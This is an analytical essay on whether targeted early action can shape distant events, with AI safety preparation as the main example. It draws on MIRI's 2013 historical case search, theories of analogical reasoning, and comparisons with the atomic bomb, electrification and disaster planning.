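# Can Long-Range Predictions Guide Present Action? How to Compare Historical Cases and Counterfactual Histories

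## Whether a distant prediction can guide action now

People often act on predictions about events decades away. A government stores seeds in case a crop fails, and a city writes its building code for an earthquake that may not come for a century. In both cases planners can use precedents, because crops have failed and earthquakes have struck before. Researchers in AI safety, which aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, are preparing for something that has never happened. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation in Berkeley that worked on the mathematics of safe AI, began searching history for evidence on whether such preparation can succeed.

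The search started from an objection to MIRI's own work. On 15 June 2013 its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to help him state the objection as strongly as they could. Even if AI is somewhat likely to arrive in the second half of this century, "how on earth can we know what to do about it ..."? By AI he meant artificial general intelligence, a system that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick 2013) is their two-month email exchange on the question, which MIRI had committed beforehand to publishing in full with minor editing.

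Muehlhauser took the question from Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher. Aaronson had asked how anyone should act on the worry that future AIs might be unfriendly to humans when so little was known about AI, and how anyone could be confident that their efforts would not make matters worse. Muehlhauser first read this as a point about the difficulty of acting early, but when he asked, he learned that Aaronson's point was about timing. Aaronson thought AI was probably several centuries off, and said that if he gave real weight to its coming within a few decades, his views on today's most pressing tasks "would almost certainly be different". Muehlhauser therefore gave Sinick a version of the question in which AI may well come this century, but it is doubtful that knowing this helps anyone act now.

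Aaronson has since given up long timelines too. In *On being wrong about AI*, a blog post from late 2023, he recalls telling an interviewer in 2009 that AI might plausibly be thousands of years away, and says he was wrong. He changed his mind during the pandemic, when he saw what large neural networks could do, and went to work on safety theory at OpenAI. He concludes that ignorance about the future never justifies assuming that things will stay roughly as they are. That removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't answer Muehlhauser's question, since a person can accept that great change is coming and still have no idea which action today would improve the outcome.

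### Claim P

Muehlhauser restated the objection as a claim that evidence could support or undermine. The claim, which he labelled P, is that it is "very hard to nudge specific distant events in a positive direction" through highly targeted action today. He wrote that such action could fail by having no lasting effect, missing its target, or backfiring.

A couple aged forty live in a house with steep stairs and predict that by seventy-five they will no longer be able to climb them. Fitting a stairlift now is a targeted action, because they choose it for one specific predicted event and it is of little use if that event does not happen. Saving money and keeping fit is broad action, because it will help with many of the troubles of old age, including some they have not thought of.

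The stairlift can fail in each of the ways Muehlhauser lists. The motor may wear out long before they need it. Their knees may hold up while their eyesight fails. Or they may get used to riding upstairs every evening and lose strength in their legs sooner than they otherwise would have. Because they won't need the lift for thirty-five years, they will also get very little feedback, meaning information during the effort about whether it is reducing the problem.

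Muehlhauser wrote that P, if true, is a reason not to expect much from work such as MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" mathematics, which aimed at AI whose goals would be reliably good for humans. P might instead favour broad interventions, such as improving the institutions that make large decisions or spreading better habits of reasoning. The two kinds of action differ in degree. In the discussion under Sinick's public post of the same title (2013), one participant mentioned lobbying for government regulation of AI research as less targeted than MIRI's mathematics, though it is still about AI.

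P is a claim about difficulty, and difficulty alone does not settle whether to try. Another participant in that discussion illustrated this with a calculation. Asteroid tracking cost about $100 million and removed, on a generous estimate, a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. At the same price per unit of risk, removing a nine per cent chance of extinction would be worth $9 trillion or more. By that calculation, even an effort that is unlikely to succeed could deserve funding.

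The sceptic in the exchange had too little confidence that any action would move the risk in a known direction, a worry the calculation does not address. High stakes do not resolve it, because they only multiply the expected benefit of acting, and that benefit is zero when harm is as likely as help and just as large. For anyone who justifies early action by the size of the stakes, backfiring is therefore the most worrying failure.

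Broad action also needs evidence in its favour. The most striking story for it on the 2013 list concerns a think tank that the Ford Foundation set up in India about ten years before the country's 1991 economic crisis. The economist Lant Pritchett had said that most of the key people behind India's quick recovery had come under the think tank's influence, after a decade in which it seemed to be achieving nothing. He valued the recovery at trillions of dollars. Sinick tried to check the story, but Pritchett knew of no paper on the subject and had heard it from people involved, and a researcher he suggested did not reply. The story may be true, but it can't yet be used to show that broad action works.

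### From prediction to good effect

Muehlhauser's three failures all concern the action itself, and things can go wrong earlier than that. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013), the summary of Sinick's findings, asks how far action now "will predictably have positive effects" on events decades later. For that to happen, someone has to make a prediction sound enough to act on (S). The prediction has to guide an action (A), the action has to have an effect on the event (E), and the effect has to be good (G). The chance that the whole chain holds is a product:

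$$\Pr(S,A,E,G)=\Pr(S)\times\Pr(A\mid S)\times\Pr(E\mid S,A)\times\Pr(G\mid S,A,E)$$

Each term after the first is the chance that a link holds given that the earlier ones did. If every term were 0.7, a number picked only for illustration, the product would be about 0.24. A planner who felt fairly confident at every step should still expect to fall short about three times in four. (Luck can also produce a good result from a bad prediction, but nobody can plan on that.)

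The 2013 cases failed at different steps. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, expected automation to cause a slump worse than the Great Depression, but nearly fifty years after his death it had not. Svante Arrhenius's 1896 calculation that carbon dioxide would warm the planet was good physics for its time, but his contemporaries mostly ignored it. Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, acted on his prediction by taking out a secret patent, but according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

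China's one-child policy, which the list dates to 1978, is harder to classify. A prediction about population and resources apparently guided action on a very large scale. But fertility had already fallen from 5.9 children per woman in 1970 to 2.63 in 1980, so most of the drop came before the policy could have had much effect. Fertility later fell to 1.63, which Sinick thought might not be very different from what would have happened without the policy.

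He also could not settle whether the effect was good. Smaller families had more money and time to invest in each child. He weighed this against human rights violations, the effort of enforcing and evading the rules, and a generation of men with poorer prospects of finding a wife. He guessed that the policy did more harm than good, but he called the grounds for this "very superficial considerations" and expected the answer to remain unclear after more research.

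Arrhenius's case provides very little evidence about whether targeted action works, because hardly anyone took any. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) points out a similar ambiguity in the historical record as a whole. If successful early efforts are rare, that may be because people seldom make such efforts or because the efforts tend to fail, and only the second explanation would justify pessimism about AI safety.

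### The two judgements every case needs

Using a past episode as evidence about AI requires two judgements, and Muehlhauser asked for both in his first email. He asked whether seemingly similar cases were "analogous in the relevant ways" and how counterfactual history could clarify the picture. An analogue is a past episode used as evidence about a present one because the two share features that seem to affect the outcome. A counterfactual history is a reasoned account of what would have happened if one specified thing had been different.

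Suppose the couple with the stairs have a neighbour who fitted a lift at forty-five and is glad of it at eighty. Her experience bears on their decision only if her house and health resemble theirs in ways that affect whether an early lift is worthwhile, and if she would have been worse off waiting. If her son would have installed one the week she needed it, she gained nothing by fitting it thirty-five years early, however accurate her prediction was.

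A case can suggest that early action may have made a difference without resembling the present, or the reverse. Sinick looked at scientists who had concealed discoveries for fear of their military use. He allowed that John Napier and Robert Boyle, working in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, might have delayed new weapons by thirty years or more. But there were very few scientists then, and Sinick argued that in modern science someone else soon finds whatever one researcher hides, so he set the two aside as poor guides to the present. Cold War schemes to educate gifted children for a contest decades away look closer to AI preparation in their time horizon, but he gave up on them because he saw no way to connect them to how the Cold War ended.

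The later work kept the two judgements separate. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, studied the 1975 meeting at which biologists drew up safety rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. She first assesses how closely the episode resembled preparation for AI, and then how well it succeeded. In judging success, she distinguishes reaching a goal from reaching one that would otherwise have been missed. She also asks whether the rules would have helped if the dangers had been as real as the scientists feared. This is a fair question about any precaution, since one that was never needed may still have been worth taking.

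Some readers of Sinick's post doubted that the method could produce anything useful. The sceptic quoted earlier thought counterfactual histories too uncertain to take seriously, and gave as an example the claim that killing Hitler would have averted the disaster that followed. The same person made an exception for the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because experiments had confirmed the link. In making this exception, the sceptic conceded that some counterfactual histories are much better supported than others. But the experiments support only part of the ozone counterfactual. They can show that a chemical destroys ozone, but not what manufacturers would have done without a treaty.

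Ord (2022), writing about the development of the atomic bomb, suggests expecting no more from a historical analogue than from a traveller's account of a journey through a nearby land. Readers may learn about dangers and strategies from it, but they should not mistake it for a map of their own route.

### The search for cases, 2013 to 2020

The search went on intermittently for seven years. In the summer of 2013 Muehlhauser and Sinick listed episodes in which people might have predicted something ten or more years ahead and used the prediction to decide what to do. MIRI published the summary that September, warning that it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Katja Grace, a MIRI research assistant, resumed the work. Her *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, a historian of nuclear secrecy, dates from April 2014. In 2015 MIRI published her two long reports, on Asilomar and Szilárd, which compare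 those cases with AI preparation on features such as novelty and feedback. AI Impacts, a research group that continued the project, followed in 2016 with a list of early actions. All four entries concern nuclear weapons. Its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) went through twenty more leads and found no clear example.

The original list is worth setting out, together with how far Sinick had got by mid-August 2013.

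| Date on the list | Episode | How far Sinick got |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius's prediction of global warming | Looked into it; found the physics sound and the forecast of its human effects wrong |
| About 1935 | Szilárd's secret patent | Set it aside; thought the danger too obvious to count as a hard prediction |
| 1950–1980 | Efforts to win the Cold War decades later | Set them aside; could not trace their effects |
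| 1960 | Wiener's warnings about intelligent machines | Found them too vague to test; judged his related fears about jobs naive |
| 1972 | *The Limits to Growth*, on population and resources | Read most of the book and reversed his first verdict |
| 1975 | WASH-1400, a study of reactor accidents | Set it aside as too specific to its field |
| 1975 | Asilomar conference | Read the Wikipedia article and its references |
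| 1978 | China's one-child policy | Could not tell whether it did good or harm |
| 1980 | Ford Foundation think tank in India | Could not confirm the story |
| No date | Deliberate long-term efforts to produce revolutionary technologies | Did not investigate |
| No date | Long-term computer security research | Did not investigate |

Several of these verdicts rest on little study. Sinick sent his first assessments of Arrhenius, the reactor study and Szilárd within about an hour and a half one Saturday. The same day, he dismissed *The Limits to Growth* without having read it, largely because its authors were young and had short records. He changed his mind only after Muehlhauser pressed him to look at what the book predicted. A quick dismissal in the right-hand column is therefore weak evidence that a case offers no useful lessons.

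In his last emails, on 14 August, Sinick wrote that he had not looked into asteroid deflection either, and that he did not know enough about Asilomar to say anything of substance. He also had not read *Expert Political Judgment*, psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of how well experts forecast, which he had announced as background reading. Muehlhauser had recommended two further chapters by Tetlock on why counterfactual history is difficult, and had told Sinick in June that such history would be "necessary for this project". The emails contain several opinions on whether an early action changed anything, but no method for deciding whether it did.

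## What makes a past episode analogous to a present one

Sinick set aside Napier and Boyle as guides to modern secrecy because there were very few scientists in their day. Their world also differed from ours in many other ways, such as religion and dress, but those differences would not have affected whether a hidden discovery stayed hidden. Philosophers have tried to explain in general why some differences matter and others don't.

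An argument from analogy compares two cases, a source and a target, that share some known features. The source has a further property, and the arguer concludes that the target probably has it too, or something like it. Suppose a riverside town built a flood wall thirty years ago and has stayed dry since, and a second town downstream is thinking of building the same wall. The first town is the source, the second is the target, and the further property is staying dry behind the wall.

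An analogy does not make its conclusion certain, and the conclusion can be stronger or weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that some analogies aim to show that a claim is probable to some degree, while others aim only to show that it deserves investigation. The second town's engineer might mean that the wall will probably work, or only that a survey is worth paying for. People often quarrel over historical analogies for AI because one side is defending the weaker claim while the other is attacking the stronger one.

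### Why counting similarities fails

The simplest test of an analogy is to count shared properties. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher, thought that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, there is a probability of 0.9 that they will agree in another. But the count depends on how finely we divide the properties. "Both towns lie on a river" is one similarity, but there are three if we also count the bridge and the quay. The person who draws up the list also usually has a side in the argument, so the properties on it are not a fair sample.

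Even an honest count of similarities would include some that are irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein observed that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical form as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to think congruent line segments do. Similarly, in 2017 AI researchers met to draw up principles for their field at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where the biologists had met in 1975. The shared venue counts as a similarity but has no bearing on whether the principles will work.

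So anyone arguing from analogy has to add a reason to think that the shared features bear on the further property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found an acceptable general rule for doing this, or even a plausible candidate. Philosophers and psychologists have instead proposed criteria, which leave more room for judgement.

### What has to connect the features

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, offered an influential set of criteria in 1966. She listed the features of the two cases in adjacent columns. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the columns, and vertical relations connect the features within one column. She also used terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, the negative analogy of the known differences, and the neutral analogy of features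 of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target.

| Feature | First town | Second town | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands on low ground by the river | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Has a medieval cathedral | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Is reached by the tide | No | Yes | Negative |
| Has clay under the line of the wall | Yes | Not known | Neutral |
| Stays dry behind the wall | Yes | To be inferred | Neutral |

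Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal. The shared features must help to bring about the further property in the source, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. This removes the cathedral from consideration. It also makes the clay important, because clay stops water from seeping under a wall, while gravel lets it through. She added that no essential property or causal relation of the source may be known to be missing from the target. If a test pit in the second town turns up gravel, the analogy fails however many similarities remain. (She also required some of the similarities to be observable ones, which would rule out every analogy in mathematics.)

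Critics think the causal requirement is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour and crooked path. He knew of no cause linking these properties to the attraction of electricity by metal points, but he inferred that points would attract lightning too, and he was right. Franklin could do without a known cause because he could test his inference by experiment, and he ended his list by calling for that experiment. Someone who uses history to decide what to do about an event decades away can't run such a test, so they need Hesse's requirement more than Franklin did.

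The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave a different answer in 1983 with her theory of structure mapping, in which a good analogy matches relations rather than the attributes of individual things. Being made of brick is an attribute of a wall, while being higher than the flood is a relation between the wall and the water. "The town stays dry because the wall is higher than the flood" is a higher-order relation because it connects one fact about the town with another. Gentner's systematicity principle is to prefer the mapping that carries over the largest connected system of such relations, and she and her colleagues wrote a computer program that searches for it. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) names the mathematician George Polya as a forerunner because he had already said that analogous systems agree in the relations between their parts.

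Structure mapping explains why a nuclear arms race can remind people of competition between AI developers, although uranium is nothing like software. In both, each side hurries because it fears that the other will finish first. But a rich match does not guarantee a sound inference, because a matched feature can count against the conclusion, and nobody can tell from the structure alone whether it does. For example, biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes it a little more plausible that Mars has simple life. Mars is frozen today, so it matches Antarctica more fully than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. Yet cold hinders life, so ancient Mars was the more likely place for it.

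Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, starts with the vertical relations. His 2010 articulation model sets two conditions. Prior association requires the arguer to state a clear connection, within the source, between the shared features and the further property. Potential for generalisation requires some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference known to break it. The connection may be a cause, a statistical correlation or a mathematical proof, so Franklin's argument can pass.

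In the flood wall example, the engineer would have to explain that the first town stayed dry because the wall was higher than the worst flood and the clay blocked seepage. The engineer would then check whether each part of that explanation holds for the second town. The tide matters if it could lift a flood over the wall. The soil is unknown, so it does not yet count against the analogy, but it needs to be tested. Meeting Bartha's conditions makes an argument's conclusion worth investigating, but does not give it any particular probability.

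Bartha's encyclopedia entry, which criticises Hesse and Gentner, concedes that his own model may be too vague or too permissive. John Norton, a philosopher of science, goes further and would give up the search for a universal scheme. According to *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020), Norton holds that each analogical inference draws its strength from some local fact. Galileo, for example, could infer mountains on the moon from points of light beyond the edge of the sunlit part because light casts shadows there as it does on earth. Students of history rarely have a fact that firm. They can still use Bartha's conditions to structure an argument, because the conditions require a critic to name the link that fails, which is more useful than saying only that the cases are different.

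### When one case can be enough

The computer scientists Todd Davies and Stuart Russell worked out in the 1980s when a single source would settle the matter. Suppose that a known set of features $P_1,\ldots,P_m$ fixes the value of $Q$:

$$Q=F(P_1,\ldots,P_m)$$

They called this a determination rule. If the source and the target agree on every $P$, they must agree on $Q$. One of their examples is a used car whose value to a given buyer depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. Anyone who knows what one car is worth to that buyer also knows the value of another that matches it on all six. The source car is still necessary, because the rule alone does not give a value.

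Hardly any historical case comes with a determination rule. People do not know all the features that decided whether an early effort succeeded, and chance usually played a part as well. Let $\theta$ be the chance of success among cases that match on every relevant feature. Under a determination rule $\theta$ can only be 0 or 1, so one success shows that it is 1. But suppose $\theta$ could be anything in between, and that someone starts out regarding all its values as equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ cases, the chance they should give to the next success is

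$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

One success raises the estimated probability of success from 1/2 to 2/3. Reaching 0.9 would take eight successes in a row, and nobody has eight past episodes that closely match AI preparation.

A single case can still show that something is possible. One well-documented success would refute the claim that nobody can improve a distant event by targeted action, but not claim P, which is only that doing so is very hard.

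### The reference class problem

If one case is too few to estimate the chances of a new one, a forecaster can collect many and use their success rate. These cases are called a reference class, and it can be hard to decide which class to use. A fifty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of fifty-year-old men, smokers and marathon runners, each with a different rate of survival to eighty. Moving to a narrower class seems to help until he is its only member, which leaves no other cases from which to estimate his chances.

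The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem arises for people who define probability as a frequency, and that versions of it also arise for those who treat probability as a degree of belief or a physical tendency, unless their theory is so loose that it gives no guidance. His partial solution is to treat all probability as conditional: the man has one chance of survival given that he smokes, and another given that he runs. This removes the need for one true number, but Hájek conceded that it does not determine which probability the man should act on.

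Anyone who draws an analogy between a past episode and a present one is also choosing a reference class, even though the analogy requires only one past case and no base rate. By selecting the features that the two cases share, they select the class of everything with those features and treat the past episode as typical of it. With a different list of features, another episode would be the natural comparison, and it might have ended differently.

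The choice affects arguments about AI. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* divides past technologies into kinetic ones, such as aircraft and nuclear fission, and non-kinetic ones. Fission led to a formal treaty against the spread of weapons, while non-kinetic technologies have led to informal cooperation at best. Someone who groups artificial general intelligence with other world-changing inventions may therefore expect a treaty, while someone who classes it as non-kinetic, as the article's subtitle does, may not. The economist Krugman considers electrification a good comparison for AI because studying it helped economists predict how long the benefits of information technology would take to arrive. But he thinks the productivity boom after the Second World War, which no radical new technology drove, and the boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which ended early, deserve equal weight.

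Knowing what caused the outcome of a past episode helps narrow down which present cases are analogous to it. If we can explain why fission led to a treaty, for example, we can identify other technologies that share that cause. But finding that explanation requires comparing cases, so we first have to decide which cases are comparable, which is a milder form of the same problem.

### How people choose analogies

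People who make decisions rarely check whether a past episode is analogous to the present one. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave students of international conflict an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small neighbour, and asked what the United States should do. He varied only details that should not have mattered. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials gave their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the other, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the first version, which echoed the Second World War, recommended more forceful intervention.

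These were students with nothing at stake, whereas a government has staff who can check a comparison. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used documents and interviews to study what such checking achieved in the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Officials compared Vietnam with the appeasement of Hitler at Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, but Khong judged the Korean War the most influential comparison. It suggested that intervention could save the South, but that going too far would bring in China.

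George Ball, the under secretary of state, had objected in writing in 1964 that South Korea had a stable government and a United Nations mandate, and had faced an open invasion across a border. In Hesse's terms, he was pointing out essential differences, but his colleagues kept the analogy. They may have already made up their minds and used Korea to justify the decision. Khong replied that they also reasoned from Korea in private, and that the comparison explains why they chose gradual escalation over harsher options under consideration.

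Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught government officials at Harvard how to use history, proposed a way to guard against misleading analogies in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before discussing options, officials should write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. They should then list the likenesses and differences for each analogy that comes to mind. One of their cases was the American swine flu programme of 1976. Officials were thinking of the 1918 pandemic, and the government vaccinated over forty million people against an epidemic that never came. At an early meeting, one adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what new information would make his colleagues change course. Neustadt and May recommended asking the same question about every presumption.

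Listing likenesses and differences slows people down, which helps when a detail such as a boxcar is enough to sway them. But with lists alone, people may go back to counting. Each likeness needs a note on how it contributed to the past outcome, and each difference needs a note on whether it breaks that connection. Debates about AI could use this discipline. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of the metaphors people apply to AI, finds that many people invoke or attack a comparison so quickly that they create confusion about how to evaluate it.

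### The atomic bomb as a source

Ord gives three reasons for studying the bomb. The people involved knew from the start how important it could be, historians have documented it in detail, and all five major powers in the Second World War tried to develop it. The third reason makes the episode, in his words, "something of a natural experiment", because a reader can compare programmes that began with similar knowledge and ended differently.

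He also lists the main differences. The world is not on the brink of total war, and AI is not in itself a weapon, so he hopes there will be less of an arms race. Companies and open academic projects may replace national programmes. The development of any such technology is also complex and partly random, so even an exact repetition might turn out differently.

How much these differences weaken the analogy depends on the inference being drawn. One possible inference is that political commitment decides who succeeds. The United States left its programme with a badly run committee for three years, on about $15 million, then spent $1.8 billion in the next three and became the only power to finish a bomb during the war. In the source case, commitment and success are clearly linked, because separating the two kinds of uranium required industry on a scale that only a government would pay for. But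 the five programmes were not independent trials. The British told the Americans about a basic flaw in their bomb concept, the Soviet Union had to cut back when Germany invaded, and both the Soviet Union and Japan were short of uranium. In the target case, companies that can raise the money themselves would break the link, because they don't need a head of state's decision.

A stronger inference is that any group in a hurry could settle too quickly on a basic design, whether it works for an army or a company. None of the differences Ord lists rules this out. American, British and Soviet teams all tried to separate uranium with centrifuges and gave up. After the war, small groups made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and they proved about fifty times as efficient as the alternatives. Ord thinks the main obstacle was that the American and Soviet teams had settled on their basic design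 too quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject nuclear weapons as a comparison for anything but military AI. For accidents with civilian systems, they prefer nuclear power, which never had an arms race and whose dangers provoked a strong public backlash because they were local. This is a good objection to anyone who infers from the bomb that AI developers will race. Ord's best reply is that he studies how teams develop a powerful technology, and claims only to find hints about dangers and strategies. The reply succeeds, but claiming so little also limits the analogy's use, because planners can use hints to decide what to look into but not to judge how likely their plan is to work.

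### Electricity as a source

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, themselves compare AI with electricity, the internet and other general-purpose technologies. They conclude that AI's effects on the economy and society, though profound, will take decades. There is strong evidence that earlier general-purpose technologies took effect slowly. According to an IMF article (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam raised British productivity only after 1830. Steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy, and firms had to reorganise before they could benefit. Factory electrification followed a similar course. Narayanan uses it as his historical example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a World Bank talk with the same title as his and Kapoor's essay. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the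 old shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit the work.

Several past episodes that share a mechanism make a stronger case than one. Bartha's second condition, that the mechanism carries over to the present case, is the doubtful one. In each of these episodes, people had to do the reorganising. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that people found new mental work when machines replaced muscle, but that it is unclear what work would remain if machines replaced brains too. If AI could itself redesign the factory, the main cause of the historical delay would be weaker. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also denies that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed.

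Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that many of the obstacles are not technical. In a guide published in September 2025 on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite obvious drawbacks. Modernizing it requires agreement among institutions, which a more capable system would not produce. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of the past delay came from a shortage of skilled work, which AI might relieve, and how much came from the need for people to consent. The answer probably varies by industry, so the electricity analogy may hold for hospitals but not for software companies.

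Even where the analogy holds, it supports less than readers may suppose. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum reply from 2026, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of moving from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies" and then to "AI is normal". Slow diffusion does not justify the last step, because an AI system could do serious harm before it diffused at all, while its developer was still testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They argue that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals, and they say in the guide that this case about safety is largely separate from their case about the economy. Evidence about steam and electric motors bears only on the economic case.

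They also write that, at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would be like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They therefore favour resilience, the capacity to respond to unforeseen effects, which is a form of broad action as this report uses the term. The AI Futures Project objects to ignoring a risk just because it is not yet immediate. The history of the atomic bomb gives that objection some support, since Szilárd conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He already knew about the neutron, which physicists had identified the year before, whereas an inventor in 1760 knew almost none of the science behind a power station. The case for targeted work on AI in 2013 depends partly on whether its researchers were in Szilárd's position or the inventor's.

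## The features on which past cases are compared with AI preparation

A past case can resemble AI preparation in several ways, and how much of the relevant science people already know is only one of them. Grace chose six features for comparing cases after talking with Alexander Berger, a sceptic, about what made AI safety efforts look unpromising. Berger worked at GiveWell, which researches where charitable donations do the most good. AI Impacts used the same six features in 2016 and added severity in its 2020 survey.

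| Feature | What it means | Why it might count against an effort |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The predicted event is unlike problems people have faced before | Nobody has a tried solution to adapt |
| Low scientific concern | Highly credentialed scientists are not very worried | The effort gets little expert help, and the experts may be right |
| Complex prediction | The forecast takes more reasoning than, say, the basic physics of climate change | A longer argument can go wrong in more places |
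| Specificity of solution | The response is of little use if the problem never comes | A mistaken prediction leaves nothing to show for the work |
| Low feedback | People get one attempt, with little news of how it is going | They can't correct their mistakes |
| Early action | Work begins fifteen years or more before people expect the event | Circumstances may change in the meantime |
| Severity | The threat is grave and of global importance | It mostly doesn't, because it makes success worth more |

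The first six features support an argument against early work on AI safety: AI preparation has these features, very few successful efforts have had them, so AI preparation will probably fail. Testing this argument against history requires deciding which features each past effort had, and that is harder than the table makes it look.

### Hard cases for each feature

In 2020 AI Impacts judged a threat's novelty by whether people could reuse the solution to a past threat, perhaps with changes. This is a better test than whether the event has happened before, because a familiar event can have many new effects. In 1859 a solar storm sent currents through telegraph wires across Europe and North America and started fires in some offices. The same storm today could cripple power grids. Solar storms are fairly novel by this test, since a modern hospital can't wait for the storm to pass as a telegraph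 company could. A microbe with recombined DNA is less novel than it sounds, because, as Grace points out, gloves and quarantine would probably still be the way to handle a new disease.

Scientific concern should help an effort, if only because governments listen to eminent scientists, but an effort can have plenty of it and still fail. The essay *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* describes a thinly disguised United States facing an arms race in a new weapon. The man who calls for action has impeccable credentials and deep knowledge of the field, others share his worry, and the government has several years to act. In the real history, the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. This is a single example chosen to make a point, so it can't show that expert concern is useless.

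The Swiss National Redoubt was a system of fortresses in the Alps to which the army would withdraw if a stronger power invaded. The Swiss had to plan it long in advance because they could not build the fortresses once an invasion had begun. But AI Impacts doubted that it was a good match for AI preparation, because it required a large investment but no complex search for a solution.

This verdict depends on a change in the definition, from whether the prediction was complicated (Grace, 2015) to whether finding the solution required a complicated prediction (the 2020 survey). Forecasting who might invade Switzerland in thirty years, and with what weapons, is complicated, but fortified mountains would help against almost any invader, so the Swiss could get much of the forecast wrong and still be safer. The later definition is a better guide to an effort's chances of success because it concerns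 how much of the forecast has to be right.

Seed banks are a hard case for specificity because their seeds go unused until a crop or a collection is lost, so a bank can look like a precaution against one remote event. The vault on the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard opened in 2008 as a reserve against global disaster, and researchers made the first withdrawal seven years later because the civil war in Syria had cut them off from their own collection near Aleppo. AI Impacts took the early withdrawal to mean that either the risk was near or the solution was not very specific to long-term risks. The second reading seems right, since a reserve that can replace seeds after a catastrophe can also replace them after a local war.

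Specificity also poses a different risk from the other features. A stairlift is no less effective for being useful only on stairs, so a highly specific plan is a bad bet mainly for people who doubt the prediction behind it.

Early action looks easy to measure, since it seems to require only the subtraction of one date from another. In 1965, forty years before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Congress authorised a system of levees and floodwalls to protect the city. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, engineers designed it for a storm that might strike the region once in 200 to 300 years. If the chance in any year is 1 in 250, the chance that such a storm comes within $t$ years is

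$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{250}\right)^{t}$$

This comes to about 6 per cent over fifteen years and 15 per cent over forty. A planner in 1965 could reasonably expect several decades without the storm, though it could have come the next summer. AI Impacts classifies this kind of threat as one that has already emerged.

That classification makes sense because a long expected wait does not by itself make a case resemble AI preparation. Early action is supposed to be difficult because someone preparing for a machine that nobody will build for thirty years has to guess what it will be like. The engineers in New Orleans were preparing for a kind of storm that already existed, and their levees would have been as suitable the next year as in forty years.

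Clair Patterson, an American geochemist, is a poor match because he was fighting a harm that lead was already causing. In the 1960s he showed that lead from petrol and other industrial sources had spread around the planet, and he campaigned against its use. AI Impacts admired his inferences and noted that he seemed to expect the problem to keep getting worse without intervention. But almost everyone who opposes a present harm also predicts that it will continue, so if such predictions counted as early action, most political campaigns would qualify.

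Feedback may seem impossible when a disaster can happen only once. Grace answers this with the fear that climate change could halt the ocean current that keeps Europe warm. If we are confident that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air is closely tied to the risk, we can measure the gas and learn whether our efforts are helping, even if the current never slows. Write $D$ for the disaster and $x$ for the amount of carbon dioxide. For a small change,

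$$\Delta\Pr(D)\approx\frac{d\Pr(D)}{dx}\times\Delta x$$

Instruments measure $\Delta x$ every year, but how much the risk rises with each unit of gas has to come from theory. An intermediate quantity is therefore only as useful as the theory that connects it to the disaster. If the theory is wrong about the direction of the effect, people can increase the danger while their measurements improve.

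The planners in New Orleans had plenty of feedback. In 1871 the city surveyor, W. H. Bell, warned of storms moving up the drainage canals. According to Tulane University, hurricanes flooded the city through those canals in 1915, when 275 people died, and in 1947. In 2004 officials rehearsed their response to an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. According to the Senate's report, *Hurricane Katrina*, the resulting plans were still incomplete when Katrina struck. Some officials used the drafts with some success, but they and others ignored many of the lessons.

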